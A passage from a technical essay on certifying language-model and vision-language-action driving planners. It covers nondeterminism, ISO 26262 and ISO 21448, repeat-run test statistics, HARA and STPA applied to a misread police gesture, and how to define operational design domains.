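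A planner on a vehicle's own computer usually has no other users to compete with, which removes most of the load problem but not the hardware problem. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran language models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In the usual 16-bit number format, more than 90 per cent of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point across these combinations. In 32-bit format only 2.2 per cent did, but that format doubles memory use and running time, which is hardly practical for a planner with less than 200 milliseconds to spare. A developer who tests a planner on data-centre chips therefore can't assume that it will give the same outputs on the car's chip.

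### Similar inputs and new versions

A repeatable planner can still react sharply to a small change in the input. When two choices are nearly tied, a slightly different camera image can reverse the decision, just as rounding can. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) shows that a standard test can hide large differences in sensitivity. Two vision-language-action models for robots, X-VLA and π0.5, both succeeded from about 98 per cent of a benchmark's standard starting positions. On other object placements, which a separate model handled well, X-VLA succeeded in 22.1 per cent of cases and π0.5 in 89.5 per cent. Some of those placements may differ from the standard ones by more than a driver would call small, but the benchmark scores did not reveal the gap. Further training on the task lowered π0.5's success rate on the new placements by more than it changed the standard score.

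A new version can have a similar effect even if the developer changes almost nothing. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes four versions of a small VLA, SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. On a real robot arm, the four versions began to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials. Their errors on recorded data not used in training differed by only about 1 per cent, so the developer could not have foreseen the difference from that measure. Ten trials per version is a small sample, but a spread this large would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The related *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the same version scored differently when tested again, so a developer comparing two versions has to separate the effect of retraining from ordinary variation between runs.

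Functional safety standards require developers to analyse the impact of a software change. For conventional code, the analysis can often show that most of the program is unaffected. Retraining may alter every weight in a model, which makes this much harder to show.

### Do the standards forbid randomness?

The tables of methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development, do not forbid randomness, because their grading scale has no grade for prohibition. For each ASIL, the standard grades a method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 methods in the first edition of Part 6.

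Several of the methods in ISO 26262 assume that behaviour repeats. A requirements-based test compares the output for a given case with an expected result, and one pass is normally enough. In a back-to-back test, engineers run a design model and the finished code on the same inputs and treat any difference as an error. For ASIL D, the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which separate channels do the same job. If a comparator checks the channels against each other, two healthy planners that sample at random will sometimes disagree, and the comparator can't distinguish that from a fault. Recovery through repetition, another listed method, can hide a fault because a second attempt may succeed by chance.

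Part 3 of IEC 61508 has similar tables, but these do include the grade "not recommended". The 2010 edition gives this grade to "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at all but the lowest safety integrity level. The entry concerns software that corrects faults, and a developer may still use a technique with this grade if they can justify it, although people sometimes read the entry as a ban on AI. The same edition lists predictability of behaviour among the properties that a software architecture should have, which is the closest it comes to requiring determinism. It discourages unpredictable software but does not forbid randomness, and it lists probabilistic testing as a technique.

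Getting a neural network through part 3 is much harder than that wording suggests. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) wrote that nobody he knew who was working on the third edition saw any way for a deep neural network to meet the requirements of part 3. He did not mention randomness, and his objection applies equally to a network whose output never varies. The draft of the new part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment sorts AI into technology classes and covers class II only when used with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, which bases them on whether engineers have adequate methods for assuring the technology, not on whether its output varies. The new edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

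### Random in appearance, systematic in cause

The distinction between random hardware faults and systematic faults causes more trouble than any single method, because a planner's failures fit neither category.

Suppose a planner pulls out in front of traffic in one out of a hundred runs of the same scene. This appears to be a systematic fault, because the weakness is in the weights, every vehicle with that version has it, and no part has worn out. But the same conditions do not trigger the failure every time, so a developer may replay the scene fifty times without seeing it.

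Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writing about aircraft, explains how even a completely repeatable model can have a failure probability. Such a model is always right or always wrong on a given input, but the inputs arrive at random, so its failure probability is the total probability of the inputs that it gets wrong. Sampling adds one more quantity:

P(failure) = Σ Pr(x) · q(x), summed over all inputs x

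Here Pr(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and q(x) is the probability that the planner fails on it. In Pai's repeatable model q(x) is always 0 or 1, but with random sampling it can take any value from 0 to 1. In aviation, numerical failure targets of this kind have so far applied only to hardware, and Pai expects rules to extend them to machine-learnt components.

A planner has a failure probability, as hardware does, but developers cannot assume that redundancy will reduce it as effectively. Redundancy is the main way engineers reduce random hardware failures, and it works when the failures are independent. If two brake circuits each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in a million. Werling and colleagues give an example with three sensors that vote on whether a pedestrian is present. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively,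 and the calculated failure probability of the vote is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 failure-free stops. The shorter test relies on the assumption that the camera, lidar and radar fail independently. Developers cannot make that assumption about three outputs sampled from one planner, because all three come from the same weights and the same view of the scene.

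Repeated runs of a robot model can have strongly correlated outcomes. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 720 fixed scenes in simulated kitchens, 16 times each with different random seeds. It succeeded in 64.3 per cent of scenes on the first run, but failed all 16 runs in 22.6 per cent of them. If the runs had been independent, with the same 64.3 per cent chance of success in every scene, almost every scene would have had at least one success.

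ISO 26262 also expects developers to resolve every error they find. Werling and colleagues consider this unworkable for perception, where some failures remain however much the developer improves the system. The same applies to a planner. If retraining lowers a failure rate from 1 to 0.3 per cent, the error is still not resolved. ISO 21448 is better suited to such errors because it lets the developer assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

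### Why fixed decoding is not enough

Switching off sampling and fixing the order of the calculations would give a developer a repeatable planner to certify, but whether that planner is safer depends on how probable the error was under sampling. If a wrong manoeuvre has a 1 per cent probability at a single choice, greedy decoding removes it on that input, but if the probability is 60 per cent, greedy decoding makes it certain. A planner that always gave Gemini 2.5 Flash's most frequent answer would send everyone to the fire exit, but one whose most frequent answer was the thesis papers would send nobody there.

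With a fixed seed, a planner repeats an arbitrarily sampled decision, good or bad, only if the input is exactly the same. A slightly different image can lead to another decision even with the same random numbers. On the road, the exact input practically never recurs because the light, the camera noise and the positions of other vehicles keep changing. Even a perfectly deterministic system, as Qin and colleagues define the term, can compute the wrong output.

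Repeatability is still worth the effort because it makes failures easier to investigate, although it does not improve the planner's decisions. Investigators can replay a recorded incident and reproduce the decision the vehicle made. Developers can attribute a changed test result to a change in the model, and engineers can detect a hardware fault when two computers running the same planner produce different outputs.

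### How much one passed test proves

If a planner fails a scenario with probability p on each independent run, the probability that it passes n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, a single test has a 99 per cent chance of missing the problem. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs enough passes that a planner with a 1 per cent rate would produce such a streak less than 5 per cent of the time:

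0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 runs without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Chance that one test misses it | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 |

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a planner's failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does. At the same confidence, ten passes in ten trials, a common number in robot papers, rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent. GPT-5's perfect score over 100 runs of the thesis question rules out rates above 3 per cent.

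The runs also have to be independent. Replaying one recording 299 times through a planner with a fixed seed amounts to one test. In the simulator that Wang and colleagues used, one run with scoring takes about 111 seconds, so 299 runs take about nine hours on one graphics processor. A catalogue of 1,000 scenarios would take more than a year on that processor, although a developer with 1,000 processors could finish overnight.

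Repeated runs of a single scene x establish q(x) for that scene only. They do not measure q for scenarios that nobody has thought to test, or even for the same scene with the pedestrian a metre further left. To estimate average performance, a tester usually learns more from one run in each of 299 different scenes than from 299 runs in one, because outcomes differ more between scenes than between repeated runs of the same scene. Repeated runs make most sense for known dangerous scenarios, where even a rare failure matters. How many kilometres or scenarios a whole fleet needs is a separate calculation.

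### Is nondeterminism the main obstacle?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives considerable weight to nondeterminism, arguing that it, together with the growing size and complexity of machine-learning models, rules out the failure-rate techniques used in hardware safety, while software failures remain systematic. The repeat-run figures support part of this concern. A misjudgement that occurs in 0.1 per cent of runs has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a thousand tests, and few developers will run that many tests of every scenario.

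Salay and Czarnecki identified two other obstacles to applying ISO 26262 to machine learning, namely missing specifications and models that people cannot interpret. They estimated that a missing specification rules out about half of the standard's verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. They also estimated that if there is a specification but nobody can interpret the model, 97 per cent of the testing methods still apply, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods do. They were writing about trained models in general, before anyone used a language model to plan manoeuvres, and they had less reason to worry about random outputs from the classifiers of the time.

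Recent measurements mostly support their ranking. In a further experiment, Yuan and colleagues' kitchen robot tried 16 different sampled actions from each of 48 decision points. At 42 of those points, all 16 actions led to the same outcome, and at the other six, some succeeded and some failed. But 16 identical outcomes are compatible with a rate of up to about 17 per cent for the opposite outcome, so the experiment could not detect the rare failures that matter most in safety work.

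The stronger reason to put judgement first is that the repeat-run calculation needs every run to be judged a success or a failure. A simulator can count collisions by itself, but other failures can be counted only after someone has specified the correct response. For example, whether a planner was right to edge forward when a police officer waved depends on whom the officer was waving at. Developers can reduce the uncertainty that sampling causes by doing more runs, but they still need that specification to judge each one.

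## Hazard analysis of a planner's decisions

Developers use hazard analysis to work out which of a planner's decisions would be dangerous. For cars, there are two main methods. ISO 26262 prescribes HARA, which starts from the vehicle's functions and the ways they can fail. ISO 21448 suggests, among other methods, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from the commands a controller can give. The two methods give very different results for the example of the police officer at the red light, in which the planner mistakes a signal to the crossing traffic for a signal to its own car.

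### HARA at the red light

Companies rarely publish a HARA, but Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) published a complete one in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. The unmanned vehicle follows a maintenance vehicle along the hard shoulder of German motorways at no more than 12 km/h. They took the vehicle's functions from a written description of the system, listed how each could malfunction and derived the resulting hazards. They then combined the hazards with operational scenarios and assigned ASILs and safety goals to the combinations.

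In the police-officer case, the relevant function is "decide when to enter a junction". Analysts often use a short list of guide words to look for malfunctions. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) uses four, which could be applied to this function as follows.

| Guide word | Possible malfunction |
|---|---|
| Loss of function | The planner returns no decision |
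| More than intended | The planner commands a much harder acceleration than the manoeuvre needs |
| Less than intended | The planner commands too little acceleration, and the car crawls across |
| Intermittent | The decision flickers between "wait" and "go" |

None of these entries describes a planner that receives correct inputs and returns a firm but wrong decision on time. An analyst may still add "enters the junction when it should wait". ISO 26262 allows this because, as Stolte and colleagues point out, its definition of malfunctioning behaviour includes unintended behaviour as well as failures. But the guide words do not prompt that entry, and no later step connects it to the officer's gesture.

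If the analyst adds it anyway, the hazard is that the car moves into the path of crossing traffic. Severity is S3, since a side-on collision can kill. Controllability normally means an average driver's ability to avoid the harm, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). With a driverless car, only other road users can try to avoid it, so C3 is appropriate.

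Exposure depends on how the analyst describes the situation. Waiting at a red light with traffic crossing is an everyday event (E4), and the sum of 10 gives ASIL D. If the description adds an officer directing the crossing traffic, the situation becomes rare, perhaps E1, and the sum of 7 gives only ASIL A. ISO 26262 warns against dividing situations so finely that the ASIL drops, so ASIL D is the better rating. The safety goal might read "the vehicle shall not enter a junction against a red light unless an officer directs it to".

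That goal forbids what the car did, but ASIL D does little to achieve it here. The rating obliges developers to protect the goal against hardware faults and programming errors, and the car in the example had neither. The scope of the first edition of ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken (ISO, 2011). The 2018 edition, as BSI describes it, is still about hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Engineers also normally carry out HARA before there is a trained planner whose mistakes they could study, because it belongs to the concept phase (*SAFARI*, 2026).

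A vehicle-level hazard is the same whether a fault or a misjudgement causes it, so developers can identify hazards once for both standards. Werling and colleagues treat HARA and the hazard identification in ISO 21448 as a single step. Developers who do this still need a way to find out why the planner might give the wrong command.

### STPA and the planner's picture of the junction

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat safety as a control problem. In their view, an accident can happen even when no part is broken, if a controller gives a command that is dangerous in the circumstances. Their method has four steps.

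Analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people concerned want to avoid, here death or injury (L-1), damage to vehicles (L-2) and delay to the emergency services (L-3). A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to leave individual components and causes out of it, and to avoid the word "unsafe", which would make the definition circular. Two hazards are enough for the junction:

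- H-1: the car is in the path of traffic that has priority (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: the car blocks a junction that the police need clear (L-1, L-3).

The second step is to draw a control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The planner commands a path controller, which commands the steering and brakes, while the cameras and perception software report back to the planner. The officer and the traffic light belong above the planner because they have authority over the car, much as air traffic control has authority over pilots in the handbook. Drawing the officer as a controller is useful here because it shows two arrows leaving the officer, one to the crossing traffic and one to the car. An analyst who sees both may well ask what happens if the car acts on a command meant for the crossing traffic.

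In the third step, analysts check each command for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, which the table applies to the command "enter the junction".

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The planner does not command the car to enter when the officer directs it to make way for an ambulance | H-2 |
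| Provided | The planner commands the car to enter on red while the officer is beckoning the crossing traffic | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner commands the car to enter before the officer has stopped the crossing traffic | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner halts the car halfway across after the officer has waved it through | H-1, H-2 |

The second row describes what happened at the red light. Its context includes the actual conditions at the junction but not the planner's interpretation of them, because Leveson and Thomas treat a controller's misinterpretation as a cause to be examined later. Analysts then invert each row into a constraint, such as "the planner must not command the car to enter on red while the officer is beckoning the crossing traffic".

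A constraint can miss a hazard if it leaves out the driving context. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated vehicle and turns each into a constraint. One requires the driving software to always provide a valid trajectory on a highway. A trajectory into crossing traffic could be valid in format and physically easy to follow, so a constraint worded like this would not have stopped the car at the red light.

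The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. A controller in STPA has a process model, which is the information about the world on which it bases its commands. Leveson and Thomas also call this the controller's beliefs. They list four ways in which it can go wrong:

- The information is incorrect. Perception reports that the officer is facing the car when the officer has turned away.
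- The information is correct, but the controller misinterprets or ignores it. The planner receives the gesture, the officer's position and the crossing vehicles, and treats the signal as its own.
- The information arrives late or never. A programming error delays the gesture by two seconds.
- The necessary information does not exist. The planner gets a text summary that says "officer waving" and omits which way the officer is facing.

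The second item is a misjudged situation, so STPA has a standard category for the failure that HARA's guide words missed. In a very similar scenario from the handbook, an aircraft is braking after landing when its anti-skid function makes the measured wheel speed drop briefly to zero. The brake controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and gives no brake command, although the speed reading was correct. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer disables a thruster in flight because it has the wrong location for the craft, even though the software worked as designed.

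The brake controller's belief is a variable that an engineer can look up, but a language-model planner may have no such variable. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error. The control logic is spread across the whole network, so engineers cannot isolate the reasoning behind one command. Even for ordinary control units in an automated vehicle, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, found no use in separating a flawed control algorithm from a deficient process model, because they could not tell the possible causes apart. "The planner believed the signal was for this car" is therefore a hypothesis about behaviour, which testers can support by varying whom the officer waves at but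 cannot check by inspecting the weights.

Senczyszyn and colleagues accept this and replace much of the causal analysis with experiments. They divide a delivery drone's flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and test the trained network on each part under disturbances including wind of up to 40 miles per hour, sensor data up to five frames late and obstructions over as much as half the field of view. Their search is more systematic but offers no formal guarantee. The method suits disturbances that a tester can increase step by step, but a tester cannot vary the addressee of a gesture in this way.

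### Joining STPA to SOTIF

ISO 21448 requires developers to look for triggering conditions, but an STPA does not automatically produce them. Graubohm and colleagues, working with Volkswagen, tried to obtain them for a Level 4 vehicle. They started from one hazard, too little distance from pedestrians, and identified 14 unsafe control actions from two behaviours that could cause it, failing to stop and leaving the lane. They set aside two actions that involved errors by a remote operator and derived 103 loss scenarios from the other 12. A loss scenario is a chain of causes that leads to an unsafe command or to a correct command that the vehicle does not carry out. Only 55 of the scenarios were relevant to SOTIF, since others came from broken hardware or lost communication. They linked these 55 to 18 triggering conditions, such as low sun or a wet road, and some conditions applied to more than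 40 scenarios each.

The numbers show that one hazard creates a lot of work even at a coarse level of detail. Graubohm and colleagues also point out that analysts have to supply the hazards at the start, because STPA does not find them. Other publications on automated driving often miss this limit. If analysts forget a dangerous behaviour, every later step will lack the commands and causes that belong to it.

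PlusAI, the self-driving truck developer, uses a similar combination. The only description of it is in two of the company's own blog posts, both titled *PlusAI Safety Analysis Framework (SAF)*. The first, by Lathi, Shanbhag and Dingli, introduces the method with a truck that stops on a clear road because it mistakes an overpass's shadow for an object. The second, by Lathi and Dingli, gives the details. Engineers use STPA to identify an unsafe control action and trace it to a loss scenario, which they split into three parts taken from SOTIF. The second post's example is a truck that brakes for a plastic bag.

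| Part | PlusAI's plastic bag | The same split for the police officer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Perception cannot reliably tell whether light, wind-blown debris is hazardous | The planner cannot reliably tell whom a gesture addresses |
| Triggering condition | A large, empty bag blows across the lane in front of the truck | The officer beckons the crossing traffic in full view of the car |
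| Functional scenario | The truck is at highway speed with a car close behind | The car is first in line at a red light, with traffic crossing |

The split turns a vague instruction ("prevent unintended braking") into a requirement for one component. For the bag, perception must distinguish light, harmless debris from physical obstacles. For the officer, the planner would have to distinguish signals meant for this car from signals meant for others. Testing the planner's requirement depends on how people label the signals, whereas a tester can weigh a bag.

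All of PlusAI's published examples are perception errors of the first kind, in which the truck mistakes a shadow, a bag or a dust cloud for something solid. Neither post applies the method to the language model that suggests plans in the company's trucks. The posts also don't report how many insufficiencies the method has found, so they are evidence of little more than a developer's ability to organise the work this way.

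### Treating judgement as a function

HARA can include misjudgements if analysts add the judgement to the list of functions. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, using a method called RAISE. They apply it to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera and accepts instructions in ordinary language. They focus on instructions that the vehicle should refuse, such as a passenger telling it to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

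Yu and colleagues give SimLingo five functions: process the camera's information properly, reach the destination, comment on the driving scene, align its action space, and reject dangerous instructions. The last function malfunctions when SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction, which is a misjudgement even if all the software runs correctly. They then combine the malfunctions with nine operational scenarios: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. They rate the resulting hazardous events for severity, exposure and controllability, as in any HARA, and write safety goals for the most important ones.

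Yu and colleagues extend hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) with a list of "safe events", which describe what should happen in each scenario when the vehicle accepts a safe instruction. They added these events, which get no risk rating, because HARA covers only hazardous situations, and a vehicle whose planner refused every instruction would never reach its destination.

They build two argument patterns from the two lists, as templates that a developer fills in for a particular system. The developer uses the reject pattern to argue, scenario by scenario, that the vehicle refuses dangerous instructions, and the accept pattern to argue that it carries out safe and adequate ones. An algorithm assembles both patterns under the top claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe, and it keeps dividing the claims until evidence can support each of them. The top claim holds only in a stated context,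 which includes the CARLA simulator, a camera as the sensor, and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

The same approach works for the officer. An analyst could add the function "decide whether an officer's signal is for this car" and take its malfunction, "treats a signal to others as its own", through the rest of the HARA without difficulty. But the analyst has to know before starting that the planner makes this judgement. That was easy for RAISE because SimLingo's developers designed instructions as an input, whereas nobody designed how the planner responds to police gestures.

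The nine scenarios are also coarse. Eight of them describe what the vehicle is doing and almost nothing about its surroundings, although Yu and colleagues conclude that the safety of an instruction depends heavily on context. Whether "overtake" is safe depends on oncoming traffic, for example, so someone still has to label each combination of instruction and scene. Yu and colleagues also argue for accepting safe instructions on the grounds that the simulator penalizes a vehicle that fails to reach its destination. On a real road there can be a stronger reason, because refusing an instruction can itself create a hazard, as when a car refuses an officer's order to clear the way for an ambulance. The "not provided" row of an STPA would show this hazard.

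Yu and colleagues call RAISE an initial approach and leave to future work ambiguous and adversarial instructions, uncertainty, and traffic scenes that depend on social interaction. The officer's gesture is one such interaction, and arguably also an ambiguous instruction.

### An adviser that is rated QM

Whichever method developers use, they may rate the language model's part as QM in a HARA and then leave it out of further safety work. Abbaspour and colleagues, whose hands-off driving example was rated QM, argue that this is a mistake. Under ISO 21448, as they apply it, any hazard with severity and controllability both above zero needs an assessment of the remaining risk, regardless of exposure. In their rating table, an event rated S1 and C1 stays at QM however often the situation arises, but it would still need a SOTIF assessment.

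An important task can receive a low rating in a HARA. Stolte and colleagues assigned QM to the goal that their roadworks vehicle detect people and obstacles in its path and stop for them, because people can generally get out of the way at 12 km/h. That rating is reasonable for a slow vehicle on a hard shoulder, but a failure of this function still means driving at somebody.

In a design much like that of PlusAI's trucks, a language model only advises a faster planner, and a separate layer checks every proposed path. A developer might rate the adviser QM because the checking layer carries the ASIL. This can be sound for faults, since the checking layer should catch an impossible or missing plan. But suppose the adviser wrongly reports that the officer is waving the car through. The faster planner finds a gap in the crossing traffic and enters it, and the checking layer allows the path because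 it predicts no collision. The next crossing driver, whom the officer has just told to keep moving, then accelerates into the gap. Every component worked as designed, but the crash would not have happened without the bad advice.

Severity and controllability are both above zero in this case, so by Abbaspour and colleagues' reasoning the adviser needs a SOTIF analysis despite its label. STPA leads to the same conclusion in fewer steps. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails or does not fit the situation. They also do not assume that the recipient will obey a command, so the control structure can include suggestions as well as binding orders.

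Abbaspour and colleagues' argument is stronger than their case study. The case study concerns a perception error, the misjudged location of a car, and they assume for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. It therefore doesn't show how often a QM component causes unacceptable risk, but their argument relies only on the premise behind ISO 21448, that harm can occur without a malfunction.

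### Can such an analysis be complete?

If a planner chooses among eight manoeuvres, its STPA table has 32 cells, because the analyst checks each command against four types of unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. The types also apply to a planner that writes trajectories, because an analyst can consider steering or braking that is insufficient, excessive or in the wrong direction without listing every path.

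The contexts are hard to list completely. In an extension of STPA that *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) attributes to Thomas, analysts record them in context tables. In the layout that *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes, each column is a variable in the controller's process model, and each row is one combination of values. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 rows for each command, and twenty give more than a million. Software can handle that many rows, but it cannot add a variable that the analysts didn't think of, such as whom the officer is signalling to. In the burning-building test, the model's answer changed depending on whether the user had left thesis papers inside, a variable that hardly any analyst would have included.

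*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) makes the objection more generally, calling it inherently impossible to define operating conditions that describe every situation a vehicle will have to handle. Even for a vehicle that only creeps along a hard shoulder, Stolte and colleagues needed several rounds to arrive at 17 safety goals. They added one of them late although it was closely related to an earlier one, and they warned that relying on expert knowledge alone might miss scenarios. They also cite a practical stopping rule, which treats the list as probably complete if experts who challenge it find no scenario that leads to a new safety goal. The rule only tests whether goals are missing, though, and a planner can violate a goal already on the list in any number of unfamiliar situations.

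Completeness is more realistic at the top level of the analysis. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it relatively straightforward to justify a list of accident categories, and relies on continuous review by suitable people to make the whole analysis complete. PlusAI takes a similar approach. Lathi and Dingli describe a truck that slows more than necessary in a cloud of construction dust, after which engineers add the dust to the list of triggering conditions. The omission does little harm in this case because the truck only slows down, but an unlisted condition that makes a car pull out in front of traffic may cause an accident the first time it occurs.

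The STPA handbook derives constraints on the controller's commands before identifying causes, so the constraints do not depend on a complete list of causes. For example, "Do not enter the path of a vehicle that cannot stop in time" applies whether the planner misreads a gesture, draws an unlucky random sample or hallucinates an officer. If the developer can enforce that constraint at run time, it also protects the car against misjudgements that nobody anticipated.

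How far the reply goes depends on what one must know to check a constraint. The junction needs several.

| Constraint on the planner | What a checker must know |
|---|---|
| Must not enter if a crossing vehicle could reach the car's path before the car has cleared it | Positions, speeds and possible accelerations |
| Must not halt inside the junction if the way ahead is free | The car's position and any obstacles |
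| Must not enter on red while the officer is signalling to other drivers | Whom the officer is signalling to |
| Must enter when the officer directs the car to make way | Whom the officer is signalling to |

The first constraint would have prevented the crash at the red light without any interpretation of the gesture. The completeness objection is therefore much weaker for collisions with visible traffic. Some contexts still matter, since a checker must assume how hard the other driver might accelerate, but these assumptions concern physical quantities with known limits.

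To apply the third and fourth constraints, a checker would have to read the officer's gesture correctly, which is what the planner failed to do. A developer could replace the third with a flat ban on entering against red, but the car would then ignore the police. The fourth has no such substitute because it requires the car to move, and a device that can only block commands cannot make it do so.

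Developers also cannot learn from the constraints how to improve the planner or how often it will attempt something forbidden. This is one reason Leveson and Thomas go on to analyze causes, and ISO 21448 requires a search for triggering conditions in any case. The search cannot be exhaustive, but developers can use the constraints to decide where to focus it. At this junction, they should focus on scenes in which the planner has to work out whom an officer means, because no check on positions and speeds will correct a mistake about that.

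## Defining the operational design domain of a planner

No developer can search for misjudgements on every road and in every circumstance, so the operational design domain (ODD) sets the boundary of the search. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which developers specifically designed a system. Its examples include geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes 2016 wording from the US Department of Transportation that already named road types, speed range and weather.

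An ODD states where the developer intends the system to work, whether or not the training data or the tests cover all of it. It therefore differs from both the training distribution, which is the mix of situations in a model's training data, and the set of tested scenarios. Stop signs, for example, belong to the ODD of almost any car that drives in towns, but they were missing from the drawings used to train RAP, the planner that the Carnegie Mellon students examined.

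Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that this mismatch is fundamental. People define an ODD by conditions they find difficult, such as fog or heavy rain, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers and may have different weaknesses. They give the example of an object detector that classified a piece of street art as a bus. They warn that testing against the human description alone can create false confidence, and propose probing the model to find the domain in which it actually works, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

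### Attributes that a sensor can check

Developers can write an ODD in the form that ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), prescribes. The standard sorts attributes into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). An entry might permit only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour. Entries can also depend on each other. For example, a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

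ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute of an operational design domain (ODD). This works well for physical limits, because a rain sensor, thermometer or map can show whether the vehicle is within them. A scenario adds events and the behaviour of the people and vehicles involved to what an ODD contains. Developers must compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it the scenarios cover.

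ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet where it is deployed. The vehicle therefore has to compare current conditions with the ODD and, before leaving it, hand over to a person, switch to a more limited mode or stop safely. ISO 34503 does not cover how the vehicle should monitor the ODD attributes.

Some attributes that are easy to write down are hard to monitor. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models as general-purpose ODD sensors on 2,320 images of 232 concepts, such as types of road marking and weather. The best model identified the right concept in 73 per cent of images. They considered this too low for a model to be used alone in a vehicle, but good enough for checking routes in advance with human oversight. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well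 do better. The tests also excluded pedestrians and vehicles, partly because still images are a poor test of anything that moves, so the result has little bearing on gestures.

### A noise limit for each kind of scene

NVIDIA's Priyadershi and Frtunikj asked what an ODD entry for sensor noise should contain when the planner is a VLA. They tested Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on 1,996 recorded driving clips. They ran the model on each clip once unchanged and once under each of eight disturbances: four strengths of random pixel noise (σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70, where σ is the typical size of the change), a darker image, a brighter image and two densities of artificial fog. This produced 15,968 clip-disturbance pairs.

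For every pair they measured the average distance between the planned path and the path in the recording. They defined the noise limit as the highest tested σ at which

mean error with noise < 1.15 × mean error without noise.

The limit was 50 over the whole collection. Calculated separately for each kind of scene, the limit reached 70, the strongest noise tested, in four of the six kinds with at least 30 clips. A single limit of 50 would therefore be stricter than necessary for those four kinds of scene.

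To gauge how bad the failures were, they then measured how far the disturbed trajectory lay from the undisturbed one. Alpamayo R1 writes an explanation with each trajectory, and they used only the 5,443 pairs in which the explanation changed, because an earlier study of theirs had found much larger trajectory changes in such cases. A model that sums bell curves fitted the distances best with six curves, which they treat as severity bands. The mildest band, with a mean of 5.3 metres, contains 35 per cent of these pairs. The two worst, with means of 76.0 and 124.2 metres, together contain about 5 per cent. Each distance aggregates the displacement over 64 points along the trajectory, so it does not indicate how far off course a car would end up.

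| Scene | Clips | Noise limit (σ) | Pairs with changed explanation | Share of those in the two worst bands | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 450 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 1,501 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 512 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 88 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 981 | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 602 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
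| Nudging right | 7 | 30 | 22 | 13.6% | 5.4% |

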